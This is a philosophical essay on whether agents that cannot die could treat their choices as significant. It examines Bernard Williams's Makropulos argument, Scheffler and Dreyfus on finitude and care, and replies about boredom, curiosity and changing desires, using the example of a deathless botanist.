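# Mortality, finitude and whether deathless agents can treat choices as significant

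## The question, and what "deathless" and "significant" mean

Most people believe they will live for ever in an afterlife, and probably even more think that would be the best outcome. Some philosophers disagree that it would be best, and the debate has grown into a small field, which Pereira and Timmerman (2020) survey in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. Much of that field concerns whether an endless life would be good for the person living it. A narrower question is whether someone who could never die could still treat her choices as significant. Martin Heidegger, Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler have all held, in quite different ways, that choices matter to people because their lives end. If they are right, an agent that could never die, whether an immortal human being, a god or a machine, might be unable to care about outcomes in the way ethical judgment seems to require.

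Suppose Ines, a fifty-year-old botanist, is halfway through a catalogue of the mosses of her region. A stroke has left her friend Paul in need of daily help, and his doctors expect him to live about ten years. She can look after him herself, or leave him to a decent but indifferent nursing home and finish the catalogue. If she has twenty-five working years left, ten is a large share of them, and her eyesight may not last.

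Suppose that Ines will never die or go blind, and that everything else stays as it was. The catalogue can wait ten years or a thousand, as long as the mosses survive. Paul is ill and cannot wait, so her choice is, if anything, easier, because she can care for him first and return to the mosses afterwards. If Paul is deathless too, she could look after him in this decade or a later one, although the decade he spends in the nursing home would be just as lonely even with infinitely many others after it. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) makes the general point that the effect of living for ever depends on such background conditions, including health, money and whether one's friends are also immortal. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, fixes several of these conditions by stipulating that everyone is immortal and knows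 it, and that nobody ages.

At least two things have changed for the deathless Ines. She no longer has a limited number of years, and she cannot lose her life. Ten years of neglect would still be the same for Paul. The dispute is over whether the two changes are enough to make her choice insignificant.

### Kinds of deathlessness

Writers on immortality often talk past one another because they have different kinds of life in mind. John Danaher made this complaint in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where he distinguished three kinds of immortal life from ordinary mortal life. In the first, a person has to go on existing whether or not she wants to. In the second, she stops ageing but can still die from an injury. In the third, she can die only by her own decision to end her life. Pereira and Timmerman distinguish only two kinds, medical immortality,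 where no natural cause kills but accidents and murder still can, and true immortality, where nothing can. For questions about choice, it helps to distinguish five kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | What can end it | What can still go wrong for it |
|---|---|---|
| Very long-lived | Old age eventually, and accident or violence before that | Everything that goes wrong for people now |
| Ageless | Accident, violence, its own decision | Everything except the decline that comes with age |
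| Deathless | Nothing | Possibly pain, failure, and the loss of friends or chances |
| Invulnerable | Nothing | No harm to itself, though others may suffer |
| Deathless without knowing it | Nothing, though it expects to die | The same as for any deathless agent |

Different arguments bear on different rows. Williams argues that an endless life runs out of reasons to go on, but his argument does not depend on the life being endless. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, points out that the same problem would arise in any finite life long enough to use up the experiences that suit a person's character. Scheffler's argument, on Danaher's reading, concerns only a life that cannot end. It largely does not apply to people who hope that medicine will stop ageing, since they are not hoping for such a life, although Danaher thinks some of it would still apply to them in a weaker form.

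The mismatch also runs the other way. One worry about immortals is that they would put everything off. Pereira and Timmerman report a reply by John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, who argue that a medically immortal person could never safely assume that another opportunity would come. They are right about her. Suppose her hazard, the chance that she dies in a given year if she has lived until then, is one in a thousand. Half of the people in her position would be dead within about 690 years. But this is a defence of agelessness. Ines is deathless, so she faces no such risk and doesn't have that reason to act soon.

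The case of an agent who is deathless without knowing it is useful because it separates the fact of mortality from the belief in it. A discussion published by the Mises Institute, a libertarian research organisation, raises this case against the novelist Ayn Rand, who held that an immortal being could have no values. Someone who became immortal without knowing it would presumably go on valuing things as before. On Rand's view, a mortal who wrongly believed he would live for ever ought to value nothing, yet people who believe in some form of immortality plainly do value things.

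Greene concludes that if the problem with endless life were only what immortals could feel, a little ignorance about the future would solve it. Greene also quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny on small children, who care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills but have little grasp of their own mortality. Kolodny allows that the children might have some implicit sense of death, or that their caring might be less sophisticated than an adult's. Taken at face value, the example shows that people can care about things without thinking about their own death.

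Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, takes nearly the opposite view. Human beings learn about finitude from other people's deaths, and Liu argues that a machine could learn the same lesson, including the language of mourning, without being motivated by it. On Liu's view, the lesson can motivate a learner only if the learner's own end is inescapable. The secretly deathless human is a problem for this as a general claim about motivation, because her mistaken belief that she will die would motivate her as strongly as a true one motivates anyone else. The claim is easier to defend if it concerns whether her urgency is well founded rather than whether she feels it.

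### Three senses of significance

Calling a choice significant may mean that it moves the agent, so that she loses sleep over it and acts differently because of it. It may mean that she has reason to care which way it goes. Or it may mean that the choice matters ethically, regardless of how she feels about it.

People can be strongly moved to do things they have little reason to do. A man who goes back eleven times to check that the stove is off has little reason to after the first check or two. Pereira and Timmerman describe a case from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz that separates motivation from worth in the other direction. Suppose Mother Teresa found every moment of her work with the sick utterly boring. Metz argues that her life would still have been significant because she helped so many people who needed it. He offers the case against Williams, and it does show that boredom is not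 enough to make a life meaningless. It is less helpful for understanding what being immortal would be like, or whether an immortal would keep working.

Greene similarly divides objections to very long lives into problems with the agent's state of mind and problems with the value of what the agent does. The argument that deathless people would drift through their centuries belongs to the first group. It leaves open whether they would have good reason to stop drifting, and it does not show that Paul's ten years in the nursing home would cease to matter. In this report, a choice is significant to an agent when she cares which option she takes and has reason to care. This definition combines the first two senses of "significant". The ethical sense is kept separate because the argument to be tested moves from significance in the combined sense to ethical significance.

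### The argument under test

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging ethically requires caring about outcomes.
2. Caring about outcomes requires having something at stake.
3. Having something at stake requires a life that can end.
4. So an agent whose life cannot end cannot judge ethically.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian critique of machine learning, defends a closely related claim. The paper argues that an AI model has no death and so lacks the kind of finitude that structures a human life, and that without finitude it has no care and therefore nothing at stake. It concludes that a human must make any decision with moral weight or irreversible consequences, because the decision-maker must be able to suffer the consequences of being wrong. This last requirement is weaker than mortality, since a deathless agent that could feel pain or grief would meet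 it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Whether the premises are plausible depends on what "at stake" means. If Ines has something at stake whenever things can go better or worse by her own standards, the second premise is hard to deny, and Paul's welfare is enough to satisfy it. But it is then far from obvious that having something at stake requires a life that can end. If having something at stake means that her own existence is at risk, the third premise is true by definition, but the second becomes doubtful, since people care about many outcomes that don't endanger them. A defender of the argument needs one meaning that makes both premises plausible.

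One influential reason for accepting the first premise, which may seem odd to anyone who thinks good judges are detached, comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher known for his reading of Heidegger, and his brother Stuart, an engineer there. Their paper *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus 1991) describes five stages in learning a skill. Novice drivers follow rules that they can apply without experience, such as changing gear at a set speed. Advanced beginners add maxims about things they can recognise only from examples, like the sound of a straining engine. Competent drivers have too much to attend to, so they must choose a plan, and they feel relief when they come safely through a curve or shock when they start to skid. After enough of this, proficient drivers no longer choose how to see the situation. They see immediately that they are going too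 fast, and have only to decide what to do about it. Experts take their foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) explain that joy at a success makes the learner more likely to see the next such situation in the same way, while disappointment discourages ways of seeing that failed. They write that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if" the learner takes in experience with this emotional involvement.

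Dreyfus and Dreyfus extend the model to ethics with a deliberately simple example. A child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where a friend is hiding, and the friend dies. Regret and guilt push the child towards a better maxim, which will also fail in some situations. After many such experiences, an ethical expert responds to each situation without consulting rules. A child who felt nothing would keep the original rule and feel no reason to doubt it. They conclude that an ethical learner must be able to feel the socially appropriate satisfaction or regret at how an action turns out.

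Dreyfus and Dreyfus make this claim on the condition that the skill model is correct, and only in so far as ethical conduct is a form of expertise. Most of their support for the model is careful description, but they do report one experiment. The international chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers arriving at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong players can do without much conscious analysis, but it doesn't show whether Kaplan had to mind losing in order to become one. Chess programs have long outplayed every human being, and no one supposes that they mind blundering, so the claim about involvement cannot hold for every kind of learner in every domain. Ethics may be a harder case than chess because it has no final score. Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that expert conduct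 is what people already accepted as ethical experts do and approve, so the learner has to rely more on their own satisfaction and regret.

Other accounts of moral capacity require less. The political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens need a sense of justice, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that nothing in his account seems to require their judgments to involve any particular experience. Citizens need a working grasp of the principles and a genuine commitment to them. That commitment shows in a disposition to act on the principles even when defecting would serve their private interests. Someone could call this disposition a thin kind of caring, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus plainly mean something felt.

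Even if they are right about feeling, their examples do not show that such feeling depends on being mortal. Fear in a skid is partly fear of being killed, but losing a game of chess can hurt even though nobody's life is at risk. The skill model requires learners who care how things turn out, but it leaves open whether only mortals can care in this way.

That burden falls on the third premise, which has at least four independent defences. Williams argues from desire that an immortal would eventually have nothing left that she wanted enough to go on living for. Scheffler argues that if time were not scarce, choosing one thing would no longer mean giving up another. He also argues from loss that ideas such as harm, danger and safety take much of their content from the fact that lives end. Danaher distinguishes this argument from the one about scarcity but notes that the two are closely connected.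 The fourth defence is existential and rests on Dreyfus's reading of being-toward-death.

Authors do not always keep these arguments apart. *The Metaphysics We Train* credits Heidegger with the thought that choices are urgent because time is limited, which is an argument from scarcity. It later grounds human emotion in biological vulnerability, saying that people fear a cliff because they can die, which is an argument from loss. A critic who showed that deathless agents can be short of time would have answered the first argument but not the second. Similarly, an immortal with a desire that never ran out would be a counterexample to Williams, but Scheffler could still ask what she gives up by satisfying it today.

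## Williams's argument that an endless life runs out of reasons to go on

Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) began as a lecture in a series on the immortality of the soul or some "kindred spiritual subject". Earlier speakers had tended to ask whether people are immortal. Williams assumed they are not, and argued that this is a good thing. He claimed both that death is ordinarily an evil for the person who dies and that a life without death would be intolerable, two views that look hard to reconcile.

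Williams says that death, in a sense, gives life its meaning. He argues for this from what people want and what makes them happy, and expressly declines to follow the existentialists who argued for it from the fear of death. His argument does not depend on anyone fearing death or even thinking about it. Someone who was deathless without knowing it would therefore not be a counterexample, because her desires would run out whatever she believed about whether she would die.

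### Why death is ordinarily an evil

Williams begins with the Roman poet Lucretius, who presented the Epicurean case against fearing death. Lucretius argued that the dead do not exist and so cannot suffer from being dead. He thought that people who feel otherwise are imagining themselves standing beside their own corpses, regretting what they have lost. He added that nobody gains by dying later, since we will be dead for ever either way.

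Williams agrees that nobody will be there to regret the loss, but his reply starts from what a living person wants. Someone who wants something has, to that extent, a reason to resist whatever would prevent them from having it, and death prevents people from having most of what they want. If Ines wants to finish her catalogue of mosses, she has a reason now to avoid dying before it is done. She has that reason even though, if she died, she would never know what she had missed.

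An Epicurean could answer that people only ever want things on the assumption that they will be alive, so death cancels their wants rather than frustrating them. Some wants do work like this, and Williams calls them conditional desires. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to go on wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. That desire gives nobody a reason to live that long.

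Williams uses the example of someone calmly weighing suicide to show that not all desires are conditional on being alive. She expects something bad, perhaps a long illness, and asks whether she wants to live through it. If she decides to go on, some desire has settled that question. The desire cannot depend on the assumption that she will be alive, because that was the question she was deciding. Williams calls it a categorical desire.

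A desire is categorical because of the part it plays in a person's life, and its object may be quite ordinary. A man's desire for good dinners is conditional if he wants them only for as long as he happens to live, and categorical if he would stay alive for them. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, stresses that commonplace sources of happiness count, as well as great projects. In a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality", which Gorman uses to fill out the earlier one, Williams says that a "nexus of projects", rather than a single project, usually keeps people alive. They can lose one and carry on, but losing all or most of them would take the meaning out of their lives.

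Williams thinks the desire simply to remain alive is perhaps not a categorical desire. If it were, a deathless agent would always have a reason to go on, since she could never exhaust it. He accepts that people have a brute drive to keep alive, and thinks humanity would wither if that drive were not stronger than any reasons for living that people can see. But a person who has stepped back and asked whether to continue wants to know what continuing would be for, and "to stay alive" does not answer her question. She needs to want something else, even if it is only to acquire new desires and satisfy them.

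Gorman extends the point to the wish for an enjoyable and meaningful endless life. A traveller who wants to get to London takes a kind of interest in finding her seat on the plane, but the seat doesn't interest her for its own sake. An immortal who took up the cello only to have something to live for would be in much the same position. She would have chosen her interests by working out which ones she ought to have, and Gorman argues that she would be alienated from them.

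### Elina Makropulos

Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, first performed in 1922, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, a physician at the court of Emperor Rudolf II, tries out an elixir of life on her. She lives on under a series of names with the initials E.M. and becomes a celebrated singer. As Williams tells it, she is now 342 years old and has been 42 for three centuries. Her life has become cold and joyless, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula.

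Čapek's own heroine is less single-minded. She spends most of the play trying to get the formula back so she can live another three hundred years, and even after explaining how tired she is of living, she admits she is afraid to die. This still fits Williams's account, because she has the drive to stay alive but, on his reading, no longer wants anything that would give her a reason to.

Williams thinks Elina is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Her age is not the problem, since he considers 42 an admirable age at which to spend eternity. Some of her isolation comes from being the only person in her condition, which she has to hide from everyone she is close to. That isolation would disappear if everyone took the elixir, but Williams thinks the boredom would remain because everyone would be stuck in the same way.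 He also doubts that much could happen in such a world.

Williams replies to the objection that she was just unlucky in her character by saying that having a human character at all is almost enough to explain her state. The "almost" allows for someone who was cold and withdrawn from the start, and who would therefore lose little by an eternity of coldness. But such a person has few categorical desires, so it is hard to see why he would want to live for ever. Even if he did, Williams thinks his example would not comfort people who want to live longer because they want to live more.

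### Two conditions and a dilemma

If categorical desires make death an evil, it seems to follow that people should hope never to die. Williams therefore asks what an endless life would have to be like to fulfil that hope, and gives two conditions, which John Martin Fischer has named the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. The first is that it should clearly be me who lives for ever. The second is that the life, as I look ahead to it, should be adequately related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive at all. Williams admits that "adequately related" is vague, and thinks it has to be, because people want to survive for different reasons.

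Williams's argument depends mainly on the attractiveness condition. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, point out that the argument would be unconvincing if it rested on identity alone. On many theories of personal identity, a person can come to care about entirely different things and still be the same person, because she has the same body or because her memories are connected. Williams treats bodily continuity as enough for identity. But someone deciding whether to go on living consults her categorical desires, which make up her character. If a future would satisfy none of those desires, it gives her no reason to go on, even if she would undeniably be the same person.

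Behrendt points out that Williams considers two ways an immortal's life could go if her character stays the same. If the same kinds of events and relationships keep recurring, they come to seem inescapable, and she grows cold towards them. If her experiences are endlessly varied, it is puzzling how her character could stay fixed. Williams answers that they must happen to her without really affecting her. In both cases, she ends up detached from her life.

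Williams calls her trouble boredom and says little more about the varied case. Behrendt argues that the varied case involves a different trouble. A woman who has had the same love affair forty times may have lost interest in what she once cared about. But a woman who watches the crafts and neighbourhood shops she values disappear may care about them as much as ever, and may withdraw from the new world to protect what she cares about. Behrendt calls this second woman alienated, and thinks that she too can stop seeing the future as a place for worthwhile activity. If this is right, an immortal could reach that point while she still had categorical desires.

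If an immortal's character changes, so that new desires keep replacing her old ones, she need not get bored. But her later life would not satisfy the desires she has now. Tanyi and Karlander use the example of Saul, who persecuted Christians until he converted on the road to Damascus and became the apostle Paul. If Saul had been wondering before his conversion whether to go on living, the prospect of Paul's religious life would not have given him a reason to. Tanyi and Karlander link this to Williams's later view that people have reason to do only what they could reach by sound deliberation from what already motivates them. Conversion, like hypnosis or brain surgery, can give someone a new character that he could not have reached by reasoning.

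Gradual change is harder for Williams to deal with. People become very different over fifty years, and each step usually makes sense to them. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish choosing eternity once and for all from being free to decide, at regular intervals, whether to carry on. Someone who chose every fifty years could perhaps always find something to look forward to, given who she had become by then. On Williams's behalf, they reply with his idea of practical necessity. People discover the limits of their characters by finding that there are things they must do, or cannot bring themselves to do. If these limits are rigid, a character cannot keep changing forever.

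They concede that it is unclear how rigid the limits are. Williams himself partly concedes this in "Persons, Character and Morality", where, in a passage Gorman quotes, he writes that a future can lie "over the horizon" of a person's interest, but that the person might recapture an interest in it if someone filled in the changes leading from here to there. This seems to be the weakest part of the dilemma. A woman of fifty can rarely name the step at which she stopped being someone her twenty-year-old self could have hoped to become, and an immortal might never reach such a step either.

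### Separate lives, Teiresias and endless enquiry

Elina's problems come from stretching out a single life, so a natural alternative is a series of lives, each with its own character and no memory of the others. Williams thinks that most such beliefs fail the identity condition, because they give no way to tell a person's rebirth from the birth of someone new. He assumes for the sake of argument that some bodily continuity solves this, and asks whether a person who did not want to die could hope for such a series.

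A series of lives offers a person no comfort if each one seems to him to be his only life. If he somehow learns about his next life in advance, he may be able to fear its pains, since pain is nasty whatever his character is, but hoping for that life is harder. His present desires will no longer apply when it begins, and without them he has nothing to judge it by. Williams adapts the Epicurean saying about death to make the point that these desires and the next life never exist at the same time. He also admits that a series of lives is the only alternative that would attract him if it made sense, because at any moment one would at least be living a life.

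Williams is less patient with the idea of living many very different lives and remembering them all, which he calls the Teiresias model, after the seer in Greek myth who lived as both a man and a woman. He objects that it ignores how closely a person's character is tied to having certain experiences and desires and not others. He thinks Teiresias would end up with no character and would not be a person, only "a phenomenon". Williams gives this model a single paragraph, and his objection is rather quick. A woman who has been a soldier, a nun and a mother, and remembers all three, usually has plenty of character. Williams would have to explain why adding more lives eventually destroys it.

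Some philosophers have imagined eternity as intense intellectual enquiry. The idea appeals because enquiry is worth doing for its own sake and seems always to open up new questions, and because people who are engrossed in it lose themselves. Williams objects that if a person loses himself completely and for ever, it becomes unclear in what sense he is the one living this life and why he should look forward to it now. People with no taste for study would also have to believe that a truer, more studious self would emerge after death.

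Williams argues that even a devoted scholar would be badly off in an endless life. Study fulfils such a person because of how it fits the rest of who he is, and it is unreasonable to expect it to feel the same if it were all he could do or conceive of doing. Williams calls it an illusion to think that the pleasure of studying timeless things must itself be timeless. This is a good objection to an eternity of nothing but study, but it has much less force against an endless life like Ines's, in which she could work on mosses for a century, leave them for her friends or for music, and come back. Tanyi and Karlander use this weakness in their reply to Williams, which they base on curiosity.

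### Boredom as a kind of perception

Williams anticipates the objection that boredom is a minor problem that a pill might cure. If boredom were only an unpleasant side effect, he says, people could simply imagine an eternity without it. But he describes the immortal's boredom as a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to how poor her relation to her surroundings has become. She is bored because she correctly sees that nothing around her can engage her any more.

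Removing the feeling of boredom would then not solve the problem. Williams points out that people can fail to be bored because they are not noticing or reflecting enough. Taking away an immortal's awareness of other times and possibilities could keep her content at every moment, but she would only understand her circumstances less well, and they would be no better. Williams concludes that an acceptable eternity would need something that made boredom "unthinkable".

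That demand seems absurdly high, since mortals are bored on many afternoons and still have good lives. Gorman defends it by distinguishing boredom with one thing from boredom with everything, and passing boredom from permanent boredom. A mathematician who cannot look at another equation after seven hours will usually be interested again the next day, so her sense that nothing was left in the subject was mistaken. According to Gorman, the immortal faces a permanent boredom with everything, because she is right that she has exhausted everything that could interest her.

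Jeremy Wisnewski went further and suggested that "boredom" in the essay just means having no categorical desires. Gorman replies with the example of an Eternally Sleeping Beauty, who has no memory of being awake and has never formed a categorical desire. She has nothing to go on for, but it would be odd to call her bored. Boredom is better described as a person's response to having no categorical desires left. An agent that never felt boredom could therefore still be subject to Williams's argument, since it could run out of reasons to go on without feeling anything about it.

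With boredom in its place, Gorman can set the argument out in steps that Williams never lists himself. Slightly simplified, they are these:

1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires to pursue.
2. Any categorical desire is exhausted in a finite time.
3. Each person's character allows her only a finite number of them.
4. So a person who lives for ever will at some point have no reason to go on living.

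If Ines could take a real interest in two hundred pursuits, and each lasted her fifty years, she would exhaust them all in ten thousand years, with eternity still to come. The conclusion would fail if she had one inexhaustible desire or an unlimited supply of new ones, so most published replies to Williams attack the second or third step. Gorman first considers a version in which the world contains only a finite number of things to want, but finds it implausible, so the limit has to come from the person. Ines could always take up Japanese or oil painting, but after thousands of years of following her interests she might be unable to care about either.

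### Which deathless agents the argument covers

Williams would predict that a human being who became deathless would eventually have no reason to go on. This does not show that her choices could not be significant. In the ten thousand years before her desires ran out, Ines would care about the catalogue and Paul, and her choices between them would matter to her much as they do now. Even afterwards she might have conditional desires, which depend on her being alive. Since she could not die, that condition would always be met, and she would still have reason to choose a warm room over a cold one.

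Elina's case is more worrying for ethics than this suggests. In Čapek's play, she learns that a young man has killed himself because of his infatuation with her, and asks whether she has to tear her hair out every time someone dies. Although his death is as bad as any other, she no longer cares. If running out of categorical desires always brought this indifference, an immortal would eventually stop caring about other people as well as about her own future. Williams describes Elina as cold and detached, but his argument is about whether she has reason to go on living. He does not argue that someone who has lost that reason must also lose her concern for others.

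Elina is ageless but not deathless, since she can die by declining the next dose. Her case still counts because the argument needs only a very long life, but a deathless person in her position would be worse off, since she would have to go on indefinitely. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) defends a more cautious reading, on which Williams needs to show only that people might, rather than inevitably would, run out of things to live for, and that anyone who did would have died too late.

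The argument also depends on what the agent is like. Williams says he is reasoning from facts about human desire, and Gorman takes the claim that everyone would run out of interests to be about human psychology. The argument would not apply to an agent whose character placed no limit on what could come to interest it. It would also not apply to an agent with no settled character, though Williams would deny that there was anyone there who could look forward to living for ever.

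Memory also matters, because an experience can go stale only for someone who remembers having had it before. A deathless agent that forgot everything each century might enjoy the same opera forever. Williams could answer that the agent was content only because it had forgotten its past, or that its life had become a series of separate lives. Neither answer shows that the agent would lack reasons to act within any given century.

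Finally, when Williams says that any endless activity would rightly bore a person, he means someone who has already lived a finite life and acquired "a character, interests, tastes and impatiences" through it. The attractiveness condition likewise concerns whether eternity can satisfy aims that a person already has when she looks ahead to it. These descriptions fit Ines, or anyone else who began as a mortal and became immortal, but not a god who has always existed. Such a god would never have formed its desires in a life of ordinary length, and would have no earlier self whose hopes its endless life had to meet.

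## Whether an immortal's desires must run out

Williams's argument works only if every desire that could keep a person going eventually runs out. John Martin Fischer denies that they all do, and offers ordinary pleasures as counterexamples. Pereira and Timmerman report that he separates self-exhausting pleasures, such as reaching the top of Everest, which people want once or a few times, from repeatable ones, such as hearing a favourite song. Anyone who plays the song on a loop will get sick of it, but it may please her as much as ever if she leaves long enough between hearings, and an immortal can leave gaps as long as she likes.

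On the other side, Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art. There will always be paintings she has not seen, but Kagan thinks they would no longer be new in a way that could engage her. Pereira and Timmerman turn this into the principle that, once any desire has been satisfied enough times, satisfying it again has no value at all. They find the principle ad hoc, and it is much stronger than diminishing returns. If the hundredth hearing of a song were worth a hundredth of the first, and the thousandth a thousandth, the value would keep falling without ever reaching zero. A defender of Williams could say that a thousandth of a pleasure is not worth living for, but would still have to explain why a long break never restores the pleasure. The principle would also apply to friendship, and Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think it would be absurd to say that,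 after enough close friendships, another would add nothing to a life.

Gorman objects to Fischer's reply, arguing that boredom comes from a lack of interest, which pleasure alone does not supply. Someone who has watched her favourite film hundreds of times may still think it excellent, but she has run out of things to notice in it or wonder about. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin had complained that Williams seems to picture an immortal's projects as a library with a finite number of books, when people keep writing new ones. Gorman thinks the picture is apt, because a person's character limits which books she can care about, and she needs a book that is infinitely long and never dull. This requirement is stricter than Williams's, since the man who would stay alive for good dinners need not find each one interesting.

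Gorman offers two desires that might meet the higher standard. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can satisfy that desire and immediately have it again. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will do different things each day, because other people's needs keep changing. The painter's case is less secure, because her pictures might improve by smaller and smaller amounts, like a runner taking thousandths of a second off her best time, until she no longer cared about the difference. Gorman sees no reason to expect such a limit, and suggests that mortals may be unable to imagine how far improvement could go.

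### Curiosity

Tanyi and Karlander propose curiosity as a candidate for an inexhaustible desire. They draw on Neil Levy's idea that people cannot picture a completed system of knowledge, because they develop the tools for understanding an answer while they are looking for it. Enquirers therefore never foresee the end of their search, so the prospect of reaching it never discourages them.

Tanyi and Karlander distinguish two forms of curiosity. Acquisitive curiosity is the drive to collect knowledge, exhaust a subject and move on. Observational curiosity is a calmer wish to see what will happen, such as what scientists will discover or how a neighbour's children will turn out. They prefer the observational kind because they fear that an immortal who lived by acquiring knowledge might change so often that she lost any settled character, or become so single-minded that nothing personal was left.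 The second fear is close to Williams's objection to an eternity of study. Someone who watches events unfold can keep her friends, habits and other interests.

Observational curiosity answers Williams's question about reasons to go on living better than it answers the question of whether choices matter. Someone who wanted only to see what happened next would have a reason to be there tomorrow, but little reason to do one thing rather than another today, except to put herself in a position to watch. Tanyi and Karlander, however, expect curiosity to lead to other desires and a concern for people, and those other desires would make her choices significant.

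Tanyi and Karlander also supply Williams's best answer to their own argument. Even a desire that can never be fulfilled may lose its power to move anyone. A man who has followed politics for forty years, for example, may stop reading the newspaper even though politics continues. Tanyi and Karlander reply that many things affect how strongly a desire moves someone, so this loss of interest is possible but need not happen to everyone. That seems right, and it applies equally to the painter and the music lover. A person can go on wanting something open-ended for ever, but whether she would depends on other facts about her.

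### Desires that come back

Jeremy Wisnewski allows that an immortal's categorical desires might all run out, but argues that they could return. Burley (2008) describes Wisnewski's two examples in *Immortality and boredom*. One man wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. He succeeds after a little under a million years, then sinks into boredom until someone invents a new instrument a few centuries later and his desire revives. Another man wants to experience every possible bodily pleasure. He exhausts them all, but recovers his enthusiasm when film, video and virtual reality arrive.

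Burley objects that the musician would have little to be satisfied about. If Gulliver raced the Lilliputians, he could win at a brisk walk against rivals who had trained for years, and he would not be entitled to much satisfaction. A musician with a million years to practise has a similar advantage over mortal rivals. Burley thinks the pleasure-seeker's life is even shallower, and points out that Wisnewski shifts from counting possible pleasures to counting ways of getting them.

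These objections work better against the two examples than against the idea of reviving desires. Burley accepts that mastering an instrument can be satisfying for its own sake, so a musician who did not care about beating anyone would escape the comparison with Gulliver. Gorman raises a more general difficulty, which is that the new instruments would have to be interestingly different from the old ones, and a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably would not be. Tanyi and Karlander ask what would motivate the musician to live through the centuries in between, when he has no categorical desires and only an uncertain prospect of a new one. They think he would need to be curious enough about the future to wait.

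Hunter Steele argued that mortals put up with spells of boredom, so an immortal could too, if the spells took up no larger a share of her life. Burley answers that percentages do not apply to infinite durations. This is hasty, because one can ask what share of her first thousand years she spends bored, then of her first million, and whether the share approaches a limit. But even a low share can include very long spells of boredom. Suppose she is bored for one year and interested for nine, then bored for two and interested for eighteen, then bored for three and interested for twenty-seven, and so on. In the long run she is bored for a tenth of the time, yet in the millionth round she is bored for a million years without a break.

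Pereira and Timmerman report Christopher Belshaw's suggestion that forgetting might also revive a desire. Roy Perrett finds a life renewed by forgetting nauseating, because the immortal either can never reach a given goal or has already reached it infinitely many times. But only someone with an infinite past could have reached a goal infinitely many times. Ines became deathless at fifty, so however long she lives, she will have done everything at most a finite number of times. Gorman worries, more modestly, that a clever immortal would work out that she had probably learnt the piano before and grown tired of it. Some people would find that thought deadening, but others would not mind.

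### Changing slowly

Williams's dilemma also covers immortals who stay interested by acquiring new desires, since he thinks such a future gives them nothing to look forward to now. Pereira and Timmerman support him with a case from Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more happy years, but she would come to hate the sports she likes, love the music she despises and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate over the treatment or refuse it.

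The treatment works suddenly, whereas an immortal could change a little at a time. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, which are each short but overlap. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and Pereira and Timmerman illustrate this with someone who gradually becomes a political extremist. But a person can object to becoming an extremist because it is bad by her present standards, not merely because it is different. David Benatar's comparison with childhood suggests that a difference in desires is not enough to remove someone's reason to live on. A small child has almost none of the desires she will have as an adult, and might find them bizarre, yet it seems absurd to say that she has no reason to live to adulthood. Williams's best answer is probably that Ines at fifty has a settled character to depart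 from, while a small child has hardly any.

An immortal could also keep a few central projects while everything else changed. Many people do this in an ordinary lifetime, changing jobs and opinions but staying married to the same person. Such a life would meet Williams's attractiveness condition, because it would always contain something she wants now. But a project kept forever would have to be inexhaustible, so this reply to Williams depends on the earlier ones. If she eventually replaced even her central projects, she would have to rely on Chappell's rope of overlapping projects.

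Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, cites a study by Strohminger and Nichols that asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance again after forty years. Participants were most likely to say the acquaintance was a different person if the change was in moral traits, as with someone no longer moved by others' suffering. Changes in memory, preferences or personality had less effect. By this measure Ines would still be Ines if she gave up mosses for music, whereas Elina, who shrugs off a young man's suicide, might no longer be the same woman. The study concerns what people say about ordinary lifespans, and Nichols now thinks such judgments are about whether someone is the same sort of person, which may differ from being the same individual.

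### Temperament and the world

Gorman concludes that whether immortals would end up permanently bored depends on their psychology. An immortal would avoid this if she had at least one desire she could pursue forever with interest, or if she did not mind returning to things she had exhausted and forgotten. But nobody can know that they are such a person without living far longer than anyone has. Philosophers who feel sure either way about whether they would enjoy eternity are extrapolating from a few decades. Burley similarly proposed in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

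Mitchell-Yellin thinks the debate has concentrated too much on the immortal's own mind. He would keep Williams's framework but replace desires with values. On his account, someone who values a thing tends to think it good, to feel glad or upset at how it fares, to see reasons for those feelings, and to want to protect or promote it. A person cannot sensibly go on wanting a watch she already has, but she may value it all her life. Repeated satisfaction therefore threatens values much less than it threatens desires. However, Mitchell-Yellin argues that it makes no sense to value something that no longer exists. Over an immortal's endless life, many things she values in the world will cease to exist, including her relationships with mortals, works of art and natural places.

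Cheshire Calhoun argued that people's capacity to engage with what they value also wears out. Mitchell-Yellin replies with the example of a woman in her eighties, married since she was eighteen, who holds her dying husband's hand and worries that he may be in pain. He adds that someone who doesn't react when her watch gets scratched may still value it but be tired or busy. The marriage shows that an attachment can last sixty years, but it is poor evidence about whether one could last for many thousands of years.

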